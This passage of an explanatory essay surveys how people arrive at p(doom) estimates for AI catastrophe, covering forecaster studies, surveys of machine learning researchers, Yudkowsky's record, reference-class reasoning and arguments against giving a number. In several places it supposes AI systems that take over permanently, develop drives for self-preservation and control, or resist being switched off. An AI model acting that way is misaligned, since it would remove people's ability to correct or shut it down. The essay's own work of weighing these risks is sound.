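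Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought first of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both groups were taking an outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out, but they chose different cases. We cannot learn from the past which cases are the similar ones. Another strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, so some participants were evidently already deferring to people they trusted.

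One participant has since complained that people routinely misread the study by quoting 0.12 percent as the superforecasters' p(doom), although the question was about extinction. Many of the sceptics thought AI would be hugely important and doubted only that it would kill everyone. The participant's own p(doom) is 20 to 30 percent, with extinction below 5 percent. The participant also guessed that the sceptics would give higher numbers today.

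The complaint that the question was too narrow is mostly fair. Besides extinction, it counted only a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or kept world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that was permanent but let most people live would not count. But the narrow definition cannot explain the whole gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median estimate was still 1 percent and the concerned group's was 32 percent.

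In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a second participant objected to how others interpreted the result. The participant argued that failing to persuade superforecasters whom the institute picked for their scepticism is much weaker evidence against an argument than failing to persuade superforecasters in general. Another commenter replied that the superforecasters in the original tournament, whom the institute had not picked for their views, had hardly moved either. Together, the two studies suggest that the arguments for AI risk fail to move most careful outsiders very far. However, both took place by mid-2023, and the sceptics said that demonstrations would count for more than arguments.

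### Whether machine learning researchers are experts on this

Machine learning researchers are natural people to ask because they understand how AI systems work, but predicting whether a technology will destroy humanity also takes knowledge they don't need to build it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested how much of the relevant theory these researchers know.

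Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. One question asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. Much of the case for AI risk rests on it. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, which makes respondents look more ignorant than they were.)

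The people who knew least about safety research tended to worry least. Among those unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 41 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15 percent of those familiar with it.

The survey data only weakly support Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Safety researchers know the terms and worry about the risk, so even a few of them could produce much of the correlation.

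People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents agreed that advanced AIs would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. When Field gave them a short text to read, usually a warning about AI or other new technologies, their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause of their scepticism, the reading would probably have changed their opinions a little more, though a single passage is a weak test.

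In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he distrusted the obvious alternative, which is to defer to people who know the safety literature well. Like Englander, he pointed out that people take up the subject because the arguments convince them, so specialists would be worried even if the arguments were poor. He noted that the arguments themselves are also selected, because a community of clever people has spent years looking for reasons to expect a catastrophe and nobody has put comparable effort into looking for reasons not to expect one.

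People who already worry about AI risk are more likely to specialize in it, which weakens the evidence from specialists' agreement but does not show that they are wrong. Epidemiologists also tend to be people who think disease matters. Selection also affects machine learning researchers, because someone who becomes convinced that AI will probably kill everyone may well stop building it. A better test of the arguments' persuasiveness would be to choose people without regard to their views, have them study the subject thoroughly, and see what they conclude. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament come closest to this, but only 11 percent of them had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk in the year before.

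### Yudkowsky's track record

No group is clearly the right one to defer to, so some people defer to an individual. Yudkowsky is a common choice, because he developed many of the original arguments and has probably thought about them longer than anyone else. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established safety researchers, because Yudkowsky had been confidently wrong before.

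In 1999, as a young man, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. A couple of years later, he thought his small team might build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours, and that it might not need much computing power. Garfinkel thought the arguments available at the time did not justify so much confidence.

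Garfinkel had admitted from the start that he had cherry-picked his examples. After a long discussion, he also conceded that he should have explained how he found them and that he had not done enough to show that Yudkowsky's errors outweighed his experience. He said he might drop another example, about Yudkowsky's use of decision theory. But he still saw a pattern of dramatic, overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. The first person to suspect that covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, for example, may have been early because they needed less evidence than others.

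Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that people who work on new questions will have mixed records, and that many others have cleaner records only because they never made a bold claim. He argued that judging people by their records also favours those who adjust their published views to account for other people's opinions, instead of publishing their independent impressions. Everyone else then ends up deferring to people who were themselves deferring. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less useful for choosing a probability.

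The two positions are compatible. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments, but not to adopt his near-certainty. Garfinkel pointed out that by 2022 most people in their circles already took AI risk seriously but disagreed about whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5 percent or 99 percent.

AI progress since the 2008 debate has partly contradicted both sides. Today's leading systems need vast computing power, and several large companies have built comparable ones at about the same time. Hanson had expected this broad competition. But he had also expected progress to come from accumulating many specialised tools and a great deal of knowledge, and he thought copies of human brains running on computers might well come first. General-purpose learning systems came first instead, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better.

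Yudkowsky also did better on one recent forecast. In late 2021 he gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave 8 percent. Yudkowsky's forecast made the result at least twice as likely, which is a modest point in his favour and more relevant than his views on nanotechnology at 20. But it is weak evidence about whether such systems would kill anyone. The central disagreement in 2008, about how fast an AI could improve itself, remains unresolved. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his model and doubts that anyone else knows either.

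### Alexander's compromise

Alexander's June 2026 essay is an example of how an informed person may weigh all these candidates. He puts his p(doom) at 20 percent, down from about 33 percent in 2023. He is more optimistic than most people who think about AI safety, but suspects this may be because he doesn't understand the technical work well enough to see its flaws. That would ordinarily be a reason to defer, but he sees most specialists in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) on one side, and most ordinary people, "normal AI experts" and common sense on the other. He gives the two sides "about equal evidentiary value", so they cancel out and his estimate stays at 20 percent.

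Alexander's 20 percent covers only the chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he gives a 30 percent chance that something else permanently limits human potential, such as a dictatorship or a war on the way to superintelligence. The combined chance is 44 percent (20 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 80). Averaging his 20 percent with estimates that include permanent disempowerment therefore makes him look much more optimistic than he is.

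He also says he gave 20 percent before he thought governments might agree to pause AI development. He now thinks a good agreement between the United States and China has about a 40 percent chance, which by simple arithmetic would lower his estimate to 12 percent. He argues against going that far because a pause is more likely in worlds that were safer anyway, and it may only delay a catastrophe. But he admits he may also be too attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low". If that is part of why he gives 20 percent, people who defer to him are partly deferring to his sense of what will sound reasonable to them.

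## Reasons to trust one's own reasoning, or to give no number

If experts' estimates partly reflect what will sound reasonable to other people, you might do better to rely on your own reasoning. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for doing so in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Other critics distrust everyone's estimates. They think nobody should put a probability on AI doom, or at least that governments should not act on one.

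### When institutions get things wrong

Yudkowsky starts with financial markets, where you can't expect to notice that a large company's shares are too cheap, because anyone who knew it would profit by buying them until the price rose. But where nobody can profit from correcting a mistake, it may last for years even if many people know about it. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. The bank's governors lost nothing personally if they were wrong, and outsiders who saw the error had no way to profit from fixing it.

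He expects similar failures where decision-makers don't bear the consequences, where they can't tell who is giving them good information, and where a better system would require many people to change at once. He also warns against seeing failure everywhere, because someone who finds it in every case learns nothing by looking for it.

Yudkowsky doesn't think amateurs can usually beat professionals. He estimates that a person might substantially improve on the world's knowledge of some subject at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work. He thinks picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts is much easier, just as guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it yourself. He took his view of the Bank of Japan from the economist Scott Sumner rather than developing his own theory. AI risk is also an existing dispute between experts,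 so his argument about picking sides is the part that applies to most people choosing a p(doom).

The obvious objection to trusting your own reasoning is that every crank believes they have spotted an error the experts missed. Yudkowsky turned this objection into a principle he called Rule M, for modesty. Under Rule M, you assume that you are as fallible as the average person who shares some very general belief with you, such as "my way of reasoning is better than average", and you ignore whatever sets you apart from the others. Some people hold that belief because they trust the Bible, others because they trust probability theory, and most of them think they are the exception.

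Yudkowsky argues that Rule M leads to absurd conclusions. Most people believe in God, so an atheist who followed it would have to become fairly confident that God exists. When he raised this with a defender of modesty, the defender replied, "Just no." But anyone who gives that answer is overruling the majority in at least one case. An atheist could defer only to eminent scientists, most of whom are atheists, but a believer could defer only to priests and reach the opposite conclusion.

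His other example is a superintelligent AI. Many people in psychiatric hospitals have believed they were far more intelligent than any human, and all of them were wrong, so by Rule M the first real superintelligence should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient.

The second example is a stronger objection to Rule M than to the modesty Lewis defends. Lewis gives more weight to better-qualified people, and a superintelligence could show its qualifications by solving problems no patient could solve. The example about God is harder to answer, because a modest person still has to decide whose opinion counts.

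Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they have already spent and can't recover. He wanted to write a script for volunteers to follow, while she wanted to improvise a session. After hearing her reasons he still trusted his own judgement, and spent about two months on a script that failed when an experienced volunteer tried it. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. From then on he was reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. Outsiders would have considered Yudkowsky the more accomplished teacher, so going by reputation would have favoured the wrong person.

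### Lewis's reply, and what follows for AI

Lewis replied that Yudkowsky's argument holds only if experts fail fairly often in ways that let a well-informed amateur do better, and the amateur can reliably tell when this has happened. Amateurs who can't tell will reject sound experts along with unsound ones, and would make fewer mistakes by deferring.

Showing that the experts are biased is not enough either. An amateur who dismisses economists as ideological may be just as ideological, and know less economics. Lewis also thought Yudkowsky's community had a poor record apart from one big success, on AI. He found the book's own examples weak, because the argument about the Bank of Japan came from a recognised authority and the medical treatment had worked for one person. The AI exception matters here, although Lewis was presumably crediting the community with taking AI seriously early, not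 with getting the probability of doom right.

Both sides of the AI dispute have bad incentives. People at AI companies gain from building the technology, and people at safety organisations gain funding and standing when others worry about it. If sceptics have bad incentives, you have a reason to discount their low estimates, but you still need a good argument about AI itself to believe that doom is 90 percent likely.

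Yudkowsky also advises people to bet on their judgements and learn from the results. He once bet $25 that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, lost, and came to trust physicists more. Nobody can learn this way from a forecast of extinction, so his method supports a p(doom) less than it supports a view about monetary policy. Yudkowsky does not claim to be certain. Hinton had described him as 99.999 percent confident, and a note in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* calls that figure "an insane degree of confidence".

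### Which past cases AI resembles

You can also check your reasoning against how similar cases turned out, without deferring to anyone. In a 2002 study, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked people when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first described their plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while the others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. The detailed planners took an inside view, which means they forecast from a model of how the particular case works. They would probably have done better with an outside view based on previous years.

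This works for shopping because one Christmas is much like another. With AI, the answer depends on which past cases you choose, as Scott Alexander illustrates in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But early human species gave rise to more intelligent ones about a dozen times, and by Alexander's account the new species wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

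A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. If something happened in s out of n cases, the chance that it happens next time is:

P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 1/102, or about 1 percent, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93 percent, for successor species. Someone who gives the successor species comparison a weight of 10 percent ends up with a p(doom) of about 10 percent, while someone who gives it 50 percent ends up at about 47 percent. The difference between them comes almost entirely from their judgement of whether AI is more like an invention or a successor species.

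Both records also have flaws. The record of inventions was bound to look safe, because nobody would be here to count one that had killed everyone. In the record of species, some lived alongside their successors for a very long time, and it is often unclear why they died out. Alexander offered the two comparisons to show that neither settles the question.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to compare AI with past inventions such as electricity, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The journalist Derek Thompson thinks much of the wider debate depends on whether they are right that AI is a "normal" technology (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026).

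People often hide such judgements behind the phrase "outside view", according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and in 2023 put the chance of AI doom at 70 percent. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he says he had heard the phrase used for counting how often similar events had happened, which was its original meaning, but also for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a large group, and distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a set of comparable cases.

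Studies like the one on Christmas shopping support the original method. They don't show that deferring to a crowd works, or that strange ideas are usually false, but calling these things the outside view makes them sound equally well tested. Kokotajlo therefore recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method. One reviewer thought this went too far, because the distinction between inside and outside views is helpful even if people misuse the words, and suggested asking people what they mean instead. Kokotajlo called that sensible but stood by his stronger advice. Either way, someone who says that their p(doom) is low "on the outside view" hasn't given a reason until they say which method they used.

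### Whether deep uncertainty means low risk

If neither past cases nor detailed models settle the question, perhaps we should admit that we have no idea what AI will do. Some people think this admission should make us less worried.

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, just as no one who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He added that thinking about the future in detail makes people too pessimistic, because describing how everything could be destroyed takes one sentence, while the many small adjustments a society makes to new technology are hard to imagine in advance. So doom will seem more likely the longer someone reasons about AI, regardless of how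 likely it is.

Cowen added that refusing to build AI would not keep things as they are. He thought the unusually calm period most Americans had lived through was ending anyway, and that international cooperation to stop AI was not a real option. He still supported AI safety work and had funded some of it.

Alexander called it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would be very uncertain about it, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us or convert us to their religion. Listing "kill everyone" as one of a hundred such possibilities would not make its probability 1 percent, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

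Alexander has a good answer to the claim that extinction is just one more unlikely scenario. AI could cause extinction in many ways, and their combined probability may be substantial even if each is improbable. But he says little about Cowen's claim that long reflection makes people pessimistic. If Cowen is right, people who have spent years imagining disasters should lower their estimates somewhat, though they can't tell by how much. Sceptics may have the opposite problem, because it is hard to take seriously a disaster that has never happened.

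Alexander then makes his own questionable claim, that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50 percent. He says anyone who gives a different figure must have a specific reason for it.

But the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If they are catastrophe and no catastrophe, equal shares give catastrophe 50 percent. If they are extinction, stagnation and a flourishing future, equal shares give extinction a third. The 50 percent rule can't apply to each of these three outcomes, because the total would be 150 percent. Philosophers call the policy of giving equal shares the principle of indifference, and its dependence on how the possibilities are divided is its best-known difficulty. Alexander raised the same objection to the list of a hundred things the aliens might want. Complete ignorance therefore supports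 neither a low p(doom) nor one of 50 percent. Alexander based his own estimate at the time, 33 percent, on having thought about the question, not on ignorance.

Cowen has not become more worried about letting AI advance. Asked in the summer of 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered, "Not much." This is compatible with his agnosticism, since you can expect a technology to advance without knowing what it will do. He has also challenged people who worry about AI to make forecasts that others could invest on. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replied that safety advocates had given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, and that it had paid off well. That suggests they understood how fast AI would grow, but it is little evidence about extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out.

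### The case against giving a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probability estimates themselves and consider three ways a forecaster could justify one to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. Insurers can estimate your risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the answer by about 20 percent. AI has no comparable set of cases. Another way is by deduction from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Nobody has a theory like that for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

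The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that even a good forecasting record can't justify trusting an unexplained estimate, because it doesn't show whether the forecaster is good at judging very small risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better.

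That figure is so high partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 percent, roughly a thousand would be enough. Testing people on small risks is therefore possible in principle, but a good score on a thousand ordinary rare events would not prove that someone could judge the risk from superintelligence.

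Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments need reasons they can explain to the public, especially when they restrict people's freedom. They don't object to people forecasting extinction for research or private decisions. They also doubt that officials understand extinction forecasts. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

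They want governments to choose policies that are useful across a range of risk levels and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They also reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the essay had many good parts but treated "unknowable" as if it meant "very low". He asked why, if nobody knows the risk, policies shouldn't also be required to help if the risk is high. He added that the essay discusses why forecasters might overestimate the danger but not why they might underestimate it. In a comment on the essay, Englander similarly argued that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

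Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, so errors that exaggerate the risk matter more. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it is no guide to what you should believe, just as an acquittal for lack of evidence doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, disagreed about policy as well, arguing that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful in policymaking.

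*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, restates an earlier position at greater length. It presents its view of the "median outcome" but does not try to quantify probabilities. It recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. But the median is a poor guide to the risk of disaster, because someone with a p(doom) of 40 percent could also expect the median outcome to be fairly normal. In slides on the same subject, Narayanan says of preparations for catastrophic risks that "we're on track". That is also a forecast, and it is harder to check without a number.

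### What changes between 5 and 50 percent

Whether a precise p(doom) is worth arguing about depends on what you would do with it. Suppose a measure would remove a fraction r of the risk, and its cost is as bad as adding c to the probability of catastrophe. It is worth taking if:

p × r > c, or p > c / r

Suppose a research programme would remove 1 percent of the risk, at a cost as bad as a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe. It is worth funding at any p(doom) above 1 percent, so people at 5 and 50 percent should both support it. Now suppose a long halt to AI development would remove half the risk, but would also delay medical advances and might cause conflict between countries. If these harms are as bad as a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the halt is worth it only at a p(doom) above 10 percent, so the same two people should disagree about it.

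These figures are invented, and people disagree about the real figures at least as much as they do about p(doom). *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* argues that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field. Cowen, who doubts that much could slow AI down, could oppose a halt even at 50 percent because he would expect it to fail. In both cases, the conclusion depends mostly on beliefs about what a halt would achieve and what we would lose by it.

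A rough number can still help people find out where they disagree. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a forum post by someone whose own estimate is around 80 percent, gives the example of talking to an employee of a leading AI company. If the employee says less than 1 percent, the author would discuss whether the danger is real, and if the employee says 80 percent, they would discuss what someone in that position should do about it. The difference between 30 and 40 percent would hardly affect either conversation.

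Private decisions depend on when a catastrophe might happen as well as how probable it is. Someone who thinks they have a 5 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before retirement has little reason to change how much they save. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent expects only an even chance of spending the money, and might reasonably save less or take time off now instead of waiting for retirement.
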